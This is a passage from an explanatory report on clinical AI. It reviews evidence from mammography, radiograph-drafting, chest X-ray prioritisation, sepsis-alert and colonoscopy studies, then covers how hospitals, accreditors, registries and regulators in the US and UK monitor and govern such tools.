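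The types of cancer detected are mildly reassuring about such overdiagnosis. The AI group had 23 more in situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. Twelve of these were of the highest grade, and the number of lowest-grade in situ cancers did not increase. But none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* adds that the trial did not evaluate cost-effectiveness and that its results may not carry over to other AI products or less experienced radiologists.

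Larger studies elsewhere found results in the same direction, although none randomised women. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that reading work fell by 33.5% in Denmark's national programme and detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens. In a German study of 463,094 women, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recalled about the same share of women in both cases.

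A screening service that copies the Swedish design has more reason to monitor its AI, because most examinations have only one reader, instead of two, who could notice a cancer that the AI scores as low-risk. Removing the second reader also removes a safeguard against the software getting worse, for instance after an X-ray machine update like the one that tripled recalls in an earlier study.

Other screening programmes have added AI while keeping all the human readings. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes one such study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram as usual without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even when both radiologists had passed it. This triple reading performed better than conventional reading, but radiologists still read as many mammograms as before and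 have more cases to discuss at the meeting.

One AI system for diabetic eye disease works without a specialist checking its answers. In a trial of 900 people with diabetes, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, according to Sánchez. The trial did not measure how many specialist hours the system would free.

### AI-drafted X-ray reports

A tool can also shorten a task without removing it. Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago, built a generative AI model that drafts a report from an X-ray within seconds, for the radiologist to check and edit. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 reports that radiologists wrote using the drafts between November 2023 and April 2024 to the same number that the same radiologists had written before.

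When radiologists used the model's drafts, average documentation time fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds per X-ray. The true saving could be anywhere from about 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the model showed no clear change over the same period, so a general speed-up is an unlikely explanation. But the study was not randomised, and only about two dozen radiologists used the drafts.

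The total saving is uncertain too. The paper reports just over 63 hours, but saving 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 reports would total 98 hours. The higher figure fits the paper's estimate that the work would need 67 shifts instead of 79, assuming eight-hour shifts. The 63-hour figure may come from unadjusted times, which give more weight to the radiologists who read the most X-rays.

Report quality did not appear to suffer. Other radiologists reviewed 800 reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and rated both groups about the same for clinical accuracy and wording. Radiologists later added corrections or other notes to 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones. The radiologists who used the AI drafts edited them heavily, changing the equivalent of 31% of the draft's words in a typical chest report and 63% in a typical report on other parts of the body.

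The Northwestern team also tested using the drafts to flag pneumothorax, a collapsed lung that can be an emergency. The system screened 97,651 X-rays and flagged 78, of which 56 showed a pneumothorax. It flagged 24 of the 33 unexpected cases serious enough for a radiologist to call the clinical team. Its flags were ready in a median of 24 seconds, while radiologists' calls came after 24.5 minutes.

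Staff never saw the flags, so no patient got faster treatment. Huang and colleagues found some patients who might have been treated sooner if staff had seen the flags. An emergency department discharged one of these patients, who had a large pneumothorax, and called them back six hours later. For most of the others, the possible gain was under half an hour.

*Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, of which 18 were retrospective and none assessed patient outcomes. The only randomised trial was in mammography. AI saved time mainly on normal scans, probably because a radiologist who agrees that a scan is normal has little to describe. A department that reads mostly abnormal scans, such as a cancer centre, would therefore probably save less time.

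### Moving suspicious chest X-rays up the queue

Prioritisation tools change only the order of the radiologist's work. The largest randomised test of prioritisation is LungIMPACT, which Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays that GPs requested at five NHS trusts in England between July 2023 and December 2024. An AI tool called qXR analysed every image, and radiologists could see its findings throughout the trial. On randomly chosen days, the tool also marked suspicious X-rays in the worklist for immediate reporting.

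| Median time from X-ray to | Without prioritisation | With prioritisation |
|---|---|---|
| Report | 47.0 hours | 34.1 hours |
| Urgent cancer referral | 15 days | 14 days |
| CT scan, if within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 46 days | 44 days |
| Start of cancer treatment | 72.5 days | 76 days |

Only the first difference was statistically significant. Prioritisation also made no detectable difference to how advanced the cancers were at diagnosis. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals shouldn't include prioritisation when they install chest X-ray AI for patients like these, because it adds cost and complexity.

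The trial compared AI with prioritisation to AI without it, so it can't show whether using qXR at all led to earlier diagnosis. In 53 of the 558 lung cancers, the AI had marked the X-ray as abnormal and the radiologist had reported it as normal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both the AI and the radiologist had marked it as abnormal. Earlier action on the AI's findings might have helped some of them. But an X-ray counted as abnormal if the AI reported anything, such as an enlarged heart, so the AI had not necessarily detected the cancer.

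Acting on every AI finding would create a lot of work. The AI and the radiologist disagreed about 28,261 X-rays (30%). Expert reviewers checked 26,505 of these and recommended some action in 4,994 (19%). The paper's abstract gives 6,750, which appears to include the 1,756 X-rays that the experts did not review.

The reviewers counted 28,133 false findings, and radiologists told the trial team that they could dismiss most of them quickly. If each took ten seconds to dismiss, the total would be 78 hours, or about three seconds per X-ray in the trial. If each took a minute, the average would be 18 seconds per X-ray, more than half the time Northwestern's radiologists saved with AI drafts.

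### Why faster flagging did not lead to faster care

Prioritisation saved 13 hours of a wait of about 46 days. Even if the whole saving had carried through to diagnosis, patients would have been diagnosed only about 1% sooner. Reporting was not the main cause of delay. In April 2025, the median wait in England was two days for a GP patient's chest X-ray report and 15 days for a chest CT.

When the next step is full, patients may not keep even the 13 hours. Suppose 300 people have had an X-ray and are waiting for a CT scan, and the scanner can take 20 of them a day. The average wait is:

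**Average wait = people waiting ÷ people scanned per day = 300 ÷ 20 = 15 days**

If 300 people are waiting for an X-ray report or a follow-up scan, and the hospital does 20 scans a day, the average wait is 15 days. Using AI to get the reports out half a day sooner moves about ten people from waiting for a report to waiting for a scan, but the average wait is still 15 days. The hospital could scan patients with suspicious X-rays first, which may well be right, but everyone else would then wait longer. The average falls only if the scanner has free slots or the hospital adds some.

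Under English guidance, patients with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. During LungIMPACT, only 477 patients had a CT within 72 hours and 172 had one on the same day, split almost evenly between the two groups. In UCLH's announcement of the results (2026), Nick Woznitza attributed the bottleneck to the steps after reporting rather than to reporting itself.

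An earlier trial without AI, run by members of the same team, sped up the next step as well as the X-ray report. Radiographers reported chest X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones straight for a same-day CT. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but the hospitals had staff shortages similar to those in LungIMPACT.

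Studies that introduce AI and redesign the pathway at the same time can't separate the two effects. Woznitza and colleagues describe an NHS trust where the time from X-ray to CT fell from 6 days to 3.6 after it made both changes. In a Scottish evaluation with 68 lung cancers, the mean time to treatment was 51 days with AI and 58 without, at an extra cost of £3.59 per X-ray. But the hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and someone to guide patients through the pathway. A second randomised trial of prioritisation was under way in Glasgow when the LungIMPACT results appeared in March 2026.

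Stroke care is organised differently, and an AI alert did speed up treatment there. Some patients with a blocked artery in the brain need a procedure to remove the clot, and specialist centres keep a team on call for it. Sánchez describes a trial at four such centres, which began using an AI alert at different times in random order. The AI checked CT scans for blocked arteries and notified the whole team through a secure messaging app. Among 243 treated patients, the procedure started about 11 minutes sooner with the alert.

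The trial was too small to show whether saving those minutes reduced disability. It also can't show how much of the gain came from the AI rather than the group messages, which a hospital could introduce without the AI.

### Installing chest-imaging AI across the NHS

England's experience with chest imaging suggests that connecting AI software to a hospital's existing systems can take a long time. In 2023 NHS England gave 66 hospital trusts, grouped into regional networks, £21 million to install AI for chest X-rays and CT scans, an average of about £318,000 per trust. Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish mammography trial, called AI-supported screening "a rather low bar to get started", since in principle a hospital only has to connect the software.

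*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025) is a study of the programme based on 51 interviews, 57 observed meetings and training sessions, and 166 documents. The networks were supposed to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools in December. The three networks studied most closely signed in March, May and September 2024, four to ten months late. By November 2024, 24 of the 66 trusts were using the tools, and by June 2025, a year and a half after the planned start, 43 were.

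Much of the delay came before any technical work began. Each network received four to nine bids, which radiologists, IT staff and procurement specialists had to assess during a busy winter. Some panel members were not confident they could tell the products apart. Losing bidders then questioned the decisions, sometimes through legal challenges. In some networks, every trust had to sign its own contract. After that, staff had to connect the software to local systems, complete safety and data protection assessments and train its users.

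Once installed, the tools added a step, because staff were supposed to assess each image themselves before looking at the AI's output. This protects radiologists' independent judgement, but it also means the tools could not save time by replacing a reading. One of their main functions was to prioritise urgent cases, which later did not benefit lung cancer patients in LungIMPACT.

The programme's effect on patients was still unknown when the team published its next report, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026). The tools went live too late for the researchers to study them in use, so they left that to a second phase. Such delays also cost money, because staff spend months on a tool before it can benefit anyone. Yet fewer than half of 31 economic studies in radiology counted the cost of adopting the tool, according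 to AuntMinnieEurope's *The cost of AI, and finding its breakeven point*.

### Sepsis alerts and early-warning scores

Risk scores usually add work because responding to their alerts is a new task for staff. The added work is worthwhile if the alerts lead to earlier treatment that improves patient outcomes, but most studies measure only how well the scores predict.

Hundreds of US hospitals had installed the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone outside Epic had evaluated it, according to Sánchez. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, its AUROC was 0.63, its sensitivity 33% and its specificity 83%, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. By those percentages, about 7,000 stays triggered an alert, roughly 840 of which involved sepsis, and the model missed about 1,700 cases. Because it caught so few cases, it had little chance of improving outcomes across a hospital,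 however quickly staff responded.

The six early-warning systems in the Yale comparison that KFF Health News described differed so much in performance that a good result for one is weak evidence for another. Even the best predictor may not help patients if nurses have already noticed their decline or if no effective treatment is available.

Lee, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Value of AI in Critical Care Using Real-World Evidence*, had to deal with this gap when they estimated the value of an AI score that predicts deaths in Korean intensive care units. They describe direct evidence that such systems reduce deaths as limited, so they assumed a benefit. The score catches 55.1% of patients at high risk, and the team assumed that an alert would lower those patients' chance of dying by 15%. Overall mortality in the unit would then fall by about 8%:

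**0.551 × 0.15 = 0.083**

The 15% comes from studies of care by intensive care specialists, some of it remote. Those patients received more attention from experts, while an AI alert relies on the existing staff to respond. If they are too busy, the benefit could be much smaller. At least one of the researchers works for AITRICS, which sells the score, and the team says its results are not evidence that the score saves lives.

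### Who does the work that false alerts create

An alert costs almost nothing to produce, but someone has to respond to it. A nurse may reread the chart, visit the patient and repeat the vital signs, then phone a doctor, who may order blood tests or start antibiotics to be safe. This work takes up ward staff's time and does not appear in the budget for the AI.

The table shows the nursing time needed to reach one patient with sepsis, assuming each alert takes ten minutes to check. The figures for the second version of the Epic model come from the four US health systems described earlier.

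| Model | Share of alerts that are correct | Alerts per correct one | Nurse time per correct alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical hospital's model | 30% | 3.4 | 34 minutes |
| Epic, second version, best result | 26% | 3.8 | 38 minutes |
| Epic, second version, worst result | 13% | 7.7 | 77 minutes |
| Epic, first version | 12% | 8.3 | 83 minutes |

More than an hour of a nurse's time would be well spent if it saved a life, but many correct alerts concern patients whom doctors are already treating. If half of them did, the time needed to find one new case would double, to nearly three hours for the first Epic model. Only some of those new patients would do better because of the earlier warning.

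Nurses also have to take time from other work to check alerts. A hospital with 2,700 alerts a year would need 450 hours of nursing time to check them, or only about 74 minutes a day. This may be manageable if it is spread over a whole hospital. If most of the alerts arrive during the evening rush in the emergency department, other patients will wait longer, and a study that follows only the flagged patients will not record that delay.

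Lee and colleagues expected false alerts to make clinicians reassess patients, and acknowledged that this could add to clinicians' workload and wear them out. But their calculation includes no separate cost for the nurse's time or extra tests that false alerts might require. In that model, a score with many false alerts would look as good value as one with few if both caught the same share of high-risk patients.

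An AI tool can produce few false alerts, as Northwestern's pneumothorax system shows. It averaged about one flag a day across 12 hospitals, and 72% of the flagged X-rays did show a pneumothorax. This is partly because a collapsed lung is visible on the image, whereas early sepsis can look like many other illnesses. The designers also excluded small pneumothoraces and patients for whom the finding would be no surprise, such as those who had recently had chest surgery.

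### Whether clinicians lose skill

Clinicians who get used to an AI tool may perform worse when it makes a mistake or isn't there. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones. The size of the effect in a clinic is unknown, because the researchers made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a real product would have, and no patient depended on the answers.

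Readers can also miss cancers because the AI did not flag them. In another experiment, ten NHS breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI. For the cancers the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without it and 39% with it. This matters for a screening service that gives most mammograms to one reader, although the interval cancer results from Sweden suggest that the gains there at least balanced any such losses.

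The evidence that skill declines when the AI is off comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspected adenomas on the screen during the procedure. In a trial of 685 patients, doctors found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with the software and in 40.4% without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%. These gains came from adding the software without otherwise changing the doctors' work. Most of the extra adenomas in the first trial were small, and neither trial measured whether fewer patients went on to develop cancer.

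Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after polyp-detection AI came into routine use. They included only colonoscopies done without the AI. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before its introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences.

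The main objection is that the study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so other changes over those months, such as the season or the mix of patients, could have contributed to the drop. Once the software was available, doctors may also have used it more for some kinds of patient than others, which would change who was left in the group without it. Three months is also too short to tell whether a loss of skill would last. Sánchez, whose search found no other direct evidence of lost skill, treats the result as an early signal, which seems right. The drop is worrying enough to justify a randomised study, but this study doesn't prove that AI caused it.

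If the loss is real, its importance depends on how often doctors work without the software. Suppose AI raises detection by 9 to 14 points when it is on, as in the two trials, and routine use lowers detection by 6 points when it is off. Average detection would still rise if doctors used the software in more than about 30% to 40% of procedures. But patients examined without it would be worse off than before, and all patients would be worse off if the hospital lost the tool, as the NHS sites did when their chest X-ray AI was withdrawn.

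A hospital could check for a loss of skill by having its doctors do some colonoscopies without AI. It would need about 330 of these to detect a fall in the adenoma detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, with the same error rates as the sensitivity audit described earlier. If the software works as well as it did in the trials, then in roughly 30 to 50 of those patients, doctors would miss adenomas they would have found with AI.

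## Who checks the model: hospitals, accreditors and regulators

Assurance means the checks, evidence and lines of responsibility that justify relying on a tool. For clinical AI, several organisations share this work.

| Who checks | What they check | How often | Who pays | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Whether each tool runs, performs and helps | As often as it chooses | Hospital | It repairs, restricts or switches off the tool |
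| Accreditor | The hospital's procedures, not its models | On application and at renewal | Hospital | No certificate |
| Registry | Results pooled from many sites | As sites send data | Taking part costs sites at least staff time | Sites see the result and decide what to do |
| Device regulator | The manufacturer's evidence, then incident reports | Before sale, and after some changes or incidents | Manufacturer and taxpayers | Recall or withdrawal |

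In the United States, checking a clinical AI model is left mostly to the hospital, because no general federal rule requires anyone to keep testing the model's accuracy once it is in use.

### A monitoring plan inside the hospital

Stanford Health Care divides monitoring into system integrity, performance and impact (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, 2025). System integrity covers whether the tool is running, produces errors or has been affected by changes to other IT systems. Performance covers whether it stays accurate as patients and medical practice change, and impact covers whether clinicians and patients still benefit.

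Each tool gets a plan that specifies what staff will measure, when they will review it, who must act if it changes and what that person will do. The table shows an illustrative plan, not one of Stanford's, for the sepsis model in the hypothetical hospital with 20,000 admissions a year. All its figures are assumed.

| | System integrity | Performance | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of inpatients with a score less than an hour old | Sensitivity, on a control chart | Share of correct alerts that came before treatment began |
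| Review date | Continuous, with automatic warnings | First Monday of each month | 1 March and 1 September |
| Responsible person | IT manager on call | Lead data scientist | Lead physician for sepsis |
| Trigger | Below 95% for an hour | Chart passes its limit | Below 25% |
| Action | Tell wards to screen by hand, then repair the feed | Find the cause, then recalibrate or report it to the vendor | Ask the AI committee to change the alert or retire the tool |

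A tool can pass the first two checks and fail the third. If doctors get better at recognising sepsis, the model may remain just as accurate but no longer provide them with new information.

Impact also takes the most time to check. If the physician reviews 200 alerts twice a year, at ten minutes a chart, each review takes about 33 hours. The yearly total of 67 hours is nearly as long as Stanford's estimate for repeating an audit in one clinical setting. About 60 of the 200 alerts would be correct, and if 25% of those came early, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way. The hospital would still not know whether the early alerts saved lives.

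The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit, reached similar conclusions with a group of health system leaders. IHI's *AI Monitoring* describes a heart failure model whose AUROC was above the usual standard, although most of its high-risk flags were wrong. This was discovered only when the oversight committee asked. IHI also recommends tracking whether clinicians use a tool as intended, since even an accurate model has no effect if everyone ignores it.

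Some organisations make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. Together they have the skills a repair may need. But many hospitals already have several groups accountable for AI and still struggle to find anyone to run the checks, so the plan needs to name one person responsible for each action.

According to Becker's Hospital Review, many of Mayo Clinic's models first go through a research protocol and an ethics board. Then, before a model enters practice, a team led by Micky Tripathi, a former federal health IT chief, helps decide whether the evidence is good enough, who will own the model and how its owner will monitor it.

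### Risk tiers

Few hospitals can check every tool thoroughly, so IHI recommends checking the riskiest ones most. Hospitals would review a model that influences the treatment of very ill patients more often than one that helps schedule appointments.

Suppose a hospital has nine tools. Checking each one for 75 hours a year would take 675 hours. If three got the full 75 hours, three got 25 and three got five, the total would be 315 hours, less than half as much.

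The saving depends on putting tools in the right tier. A clinician signs every note an AI scribe writes, but this lowers the risk only if the clinician reads the note carefully. A scheduling tool could harm patients if it repeatedly gave one group later appointments. Hospitals should reconsider a tool's tier when they use it for something new or the vendor changes it substantially.

IHI says that any tool needs, at a minimum, a fixed review schedule, named measures and a threshold that triggers a formal decision about whether to keep using it. It also says that most health systems lack the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring, and that no ready-made software can track performance continuously, break it down by patient group and detect drift. Companies do sell platforms for parts of this work, such as the one that two NHS trusts tested on chest X-rays.

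### Who can switch a tool off

Marcus Schabacker, head of the patient-safety non-profit ECRI, told a conference in November 2026 that before health systems introduce a tool, they should decide who has the authority to intervene. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026) separates this authority into three decisions: overriding the tool for one patient, suspending it across a unit, and returning it to use.

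Different people should decide whether to disregard an alert and whether to suspend the model. If the sepsis model starts flagging almost every patient one night at two in the morning, a nurse should be able to disregard an alert that is plainly wrong, and a senior clinician on call should be able to suspend the model for the ward. If only the AI committee can suspend it, and the committee meets once a month, the false alerts could continue for weeks.

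Restarting the tool should take more evidence than suspending it, because the fault may recur. Before a restart, the hospital could require the data scientist to confirm the cause and test the repaired model on recent patients. Health Data Management suggests drills to test whether a protocol works. A drill on a night shift would probably be the most informative.

Schabacker also questioned how much protection a clinician's review provides. A hospital can require a radiologist to look at every X-ray that AI has read, but a quick glance may not catch the AI's mistakes. The hospital has to decide what the radiologist should check and then audit those checks, for instance by having a second radiologist read a sample of the same X-rays.

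*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) suggests "sunset" clauses for systems that change over time and that nobody can monitor properly. The licence for such a system would expire after a short period unless the system was validated again. This would stop a forgotten tool from running for years, but a hospital could also lose a useful one because nobody had time to revalidate it. The paper also says hospitals need a plan for removing a failing tool safely.

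### What to put in the contract

A hospital needs the vendor's cooperation to monitor a vendor's model properly, and it has the most leverage before it signs the contract. The evidence in earlier sections suggests several terms to ask for.

| Subject | Term | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Training data, test results and known limits, at purchase and at each update | The hospital can judge whether the evidence fits its patients |
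| Updates | Advance notice, and time to run both versions on the same patients | A better average can hide worse results for some patients |
| Going back | The right to keep or restore the old version for a set period | The hospital may find a fault only after the switch |
| Data | Access to inputs, scores and alert times until labels arrive | A model that predicts death within 180 days needs at least six months of records |
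| Faults | A repair deadline, and notice of faults found at other hospitals | One hospital's discovery can protect patients elsewhere |
| Suspension | No fee while a vendor's fault keeps the tool off | The hospital should not have a financial reason to leave it on |

Hospitals also need to agree with manufacturers on who may change a model's threshold. Rotalinti and colleagues treat this as an intentional change by the manufacturer and warn that it can greatly affect safety, but a hospital might see it as an ordinary local setting. If the contract doesn't cover threshold changes, each side could assume that the other has tested the new threshold.

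Good contract terms can't make a vendor continue with a product. Mayo had to end a project that used generative AI to summarise patients' outside medical records, because the underlying model performed worse than expected and the technology partner stopped investing in it. Mayo had also funded a second team with a different approach, which most hospitals can't afford to do, and now uses that team's tool.

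Small hospitals also have less bargaining power. A vendor with hundreds of customers has little reason to rewrite its contract for one small hospital, so these hospitals may do better by negotiating as a group or adopting terms that a larger system has already won.

### Certificates for hospitals

The Joint Commission is the largest accreditor of US hospitals. In September 2025 it published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems and technology companies. National Law Review calls the guidance the first formal framework for AI from a US accrediting body. Its seven elements include governance, continued quality monitoring and voluntary reporting of safety problems, according to *Joint Commission issues AI guidance for healthcare organizations* in Becker's Hospital Review. The Joint Commission and CHAI describe the guidance as "an initial,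 high-level document".

In June 2026 the Joint Commission began certifying organisations for responsible use of AI. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the programme is voluntary and assesses areas such as governance, data management and monitoring. The programme doesn't certify individual products. A certified hospital with a good monitoring procedure could therefore still be using a poor sepsis model that the procedure hasn't yet detected.

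Hackensack Meridian Health in New Jersey became the first health system to earn the certificate in August 2026. Its medical informatics chief said it had been refining its AI governance for years (Hughes, 2026, *Hackensack Meridian Health first to earn Joint Commission's responsible health AI certification*). The system may therefore have earned the certificate for work it would have done anyway. To show that certification improves monitoring, researchers would have to compare hospitals' monitoring before and after they apply, ideally alongside that of similar hospitals that don't apply.

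The Joint Commission says the scheme is also meant for small rural clinics (Healthcare Dive, *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?*, 2026). Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, can apply, and CHAI has published playbooks to help organisations set up AI governance (Healthcare Innovation, *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*). Playbooks reduce the time needed to write a policy, but they help less if a hospital has no data scientist to carry it out.

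Other accreditors have started their own schemes. URAC, a US healthcare accreditor, gave its first three AI accreditations to Guidehealth, RediMinds and SandsRx (Pennic, 2026, *URAC Awards First Health Care Artificial Intelligence Accreditations*), none of which is a hospital. On 2 December 2026, the American College of Radiology launched a programme to assess how imaging facilities govern, install and monitor AI. It will start with ten pilot sites in 2027 (Jeffries, 2026, *ACR launches world's 1st AI accreditation program for radiology facilities*), so its effect on monitoring is still unknown.

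### Pooling results and reporting faults

The American College of Radiology also runs a registry, Assess-AI. Imaging departments send it their AI tools' results and information from the radiologists' reports, and can compare their figures with those from other sites.

Pooling helps most with rare conditions. A screening service that reads 40 mammograms a day needs about eight months to collect enough cancers to detect a ten-point fall in sensitivity, but ten such services could collect enough together in less than four weeks. If a vendor's update made the tool worse everywhere, a registry could find the problem long before any one service did.

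But pooling can hide a fault at one site. If sensitivity fell to 50% at one of the ten services and stayed at 80% at the others, the pooled figure would be 77%. A registry therefore has to report results by site, scanner and software version, and some of those groups will again be small. It also uses the radiologist's report as the label, and that report may repeat the AI's mistakes.

Hospitals can also report individual faults. ECRI opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors in August 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*), and Schabacker said in November that reports were arriving. Reports are a good way to discover unexpected kinds of failure, but they don't show how often those failures occur, because nobody reports the times a tool worked.

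In November Schabacker also announced that the FDA had given ECRI a contract to help develop a framework for measuring how AI devices perform over time in everyday clinical use. ECRI is looking for US hospitals to help build it. Health Data Management reported that he gave no timetable, contract value or names of participating hospitals. The framework could eventually fill part of the gap between a device's approval and the first report of harm, but hospitals can't use it yet.

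### Independent assurance laboratories

Another way to share the work is to have independent laboratories test models for everyone. Nigam Shah, Micky Tripathi and others proposed a national network of them in *JAMA* in December 2023. A developer would submit a model, and a laboratory would test it on data from several hospitals and report how well it worked for different groups of patients. Hospitals could then compare products on the same data without each running its own analysis on a supercomputer, the way researchers at Yale did for early warning systems.

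Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that such laboratories could favour large, established companies, some of which belong to CHAI. Part of the concern is a conflict of interest, because an academic hospital that runs a laboratory may also develop or invest in AI and would then be testing its competitors' products.

The second is cost. If a test cost $100,000, a vendor with 731 hospital customers would pay about $137 per customer, while a start-up with ten would pay $10,000. If hospitals refused to buy untested products, some start-ups might never enter the market.

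A laboratory could also help small companies. Without one, a start-up has to prove its product separately to each hospital, and hospitals may choose a well-known vendor because they can't evaluate the alternatives. The laboratories' effect on competition therefore depends on who owns them, what they charge and whether testing is optional. Charging small firms low fees and banning laboratories from testing their rivals' products would answer much of the objection.

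No central test could replace local validation, because a laboratory can't choose the threshold for a hospital whose patients are not in its data.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The main legal duties differ in whom they apply to and whether they are in force.

| Rule | Who must act | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US reporting of serious harm from devices | Manufacturers and hospitals | In force |
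| US ban on discrimination through decision-support tools | Hospitals and others that receive federal health funds | In force |
| US disclosure about predictive tools in certified record software | Record vendors | In force until 28 December |
| NHS clinical safety standards in England | Suppliers and NHS organisations | In force |
| Monitoring of devices after sale in Great Britain | Manufacturers | In force since June 2025 |
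| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturers | In force since May 2021 |
| EU AI Act's duties for AI in medical devices | Manufacturers and hospitals | Not yet in force |

### The FDA and pre-agreed changes

The FDA normally requires a manufacturer to submit a new application before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This could discourage useful updates to AI devices, so in 2022 Congress allowed the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The FDA issued its final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

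In the plan's three parts, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a plan for software that finds lung nodules might allow retraining on images from new scanners, provided that sensitivity on a fixed set of test scans fell by no more than one percentage point. If an update passes, the manufacturer can release it without another application. Adding a second disease would fall outside the plan and would probably need a new application.

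These plans speed up updates and commit the manufacturer to tests in advance, but they don't require hospitals to check the new version on their own patients. An update could pass a test of average sensitivity and still do worse for some patients, as happened with some interval cancers in the Norwegian comparison of two versions of a mammography model.

Once a device is on sale, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries linked to devices. A gradual loss of accuracy might never lead to a report. In September 2025 the FDA, without creating any new duties, asked the public how best to measure AI devices' performance in practice, including which metrics to use, where to get the data and what should trigger a response.

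The FDA is still developing its approach to generative AI. The American Hospital Association sent it recommendations on possible regulatory frameworks in October 2026 (AHA News' *AHA details recommendations to FDA on regulatory frameworks for GenAI-enabled medical devices* (2026)). Many predictive tools inside electronic health records are outside the FDA's device review.

### The US disclosure rule and its repeal

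The main federal check on those tools has been a disclosure rule from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC). ONC certifies electronic record software, and hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programmes. ONC's HTI-1 rule replaced the older certification requirement for clinical decision support with a broader one, as the law firm Hooper Lundy explains.

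Since January 2025, vendors of certified software have had to give users 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, including who built and funded it, what data it was trained on, how well it performs and how the vendor will monitor it. Vendors also have to manage each tool's risks. These requirements don't cover models that hospitals build themselves or buy elsewhere.

A new rule, HTI-5, removes both requirements. ONC published it on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, except for a few provisions that start on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC first proposed removing 34 of the 60 certification criteria, according to a letter from the California Attorney General (2026). The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven, but it still removes the AI disclosures.

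Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the government's reasons as follows: clinicians rarely opened the information while caring for patients, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms fell under the FDA and the nondiscrimination rule. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) adds that lower barriers to certification should bring more competitors and give hospitals more choice.

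Most public comments opposed the change to AI disclosures. Some pointed out that the information was mainly useful to the people who buy tools and oversee their safety, not to doctors at the bedside. This is a strong reply to the government's first reason, because a hospital's AI committee may consult the document only a few times but needs it to compare the vendor's promises with the tool's later performance.

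The government's third reason is even weaker for tools that the FDA doesn't review. The nondiscrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by their decision-support tools, so a hospital could comply while using a model that had become equally inaccurate for everyone.

However, the burden on vendors was real. Pennic (2026) reports in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* that the government expects HTI-5 to save $108.1 million a year, worth $1.55 billion today if the savings continue indefinitely. These savings come from all the rule's changes, not only those for AI. Spread over roughly 6,000 US hospitals, the annual saving is about $18,000 each, or 180 hours of staff time at an assumed $100 an hour. If hospitals had to spend more than that each year to get the same information through contracts and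 tests, the rule would cost the health system more than it saved.

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 items in their purchase agreements and again with every update. Large health systems can probably do this. The National Rural Health Association says that it supported HTI-1 partly because the rule made algorithms more transparent, and that rural hospitals invested heavily to comply (NRHA). A rule on vendors can give small hospitals information they couldn't negotiate for, even when adapting to it costs them money.

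### The United Kingdom

In England, two NHS standards cover the safety of health software, including AI. DCB0129 applies to the supplier and DCB0160 to the organisation that uses the software. Each must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer, keep a log of possible hazards and write a safety case explaining why the remaining risks are acceptable. Both must review this work when the software changes, and each pays for its own part.

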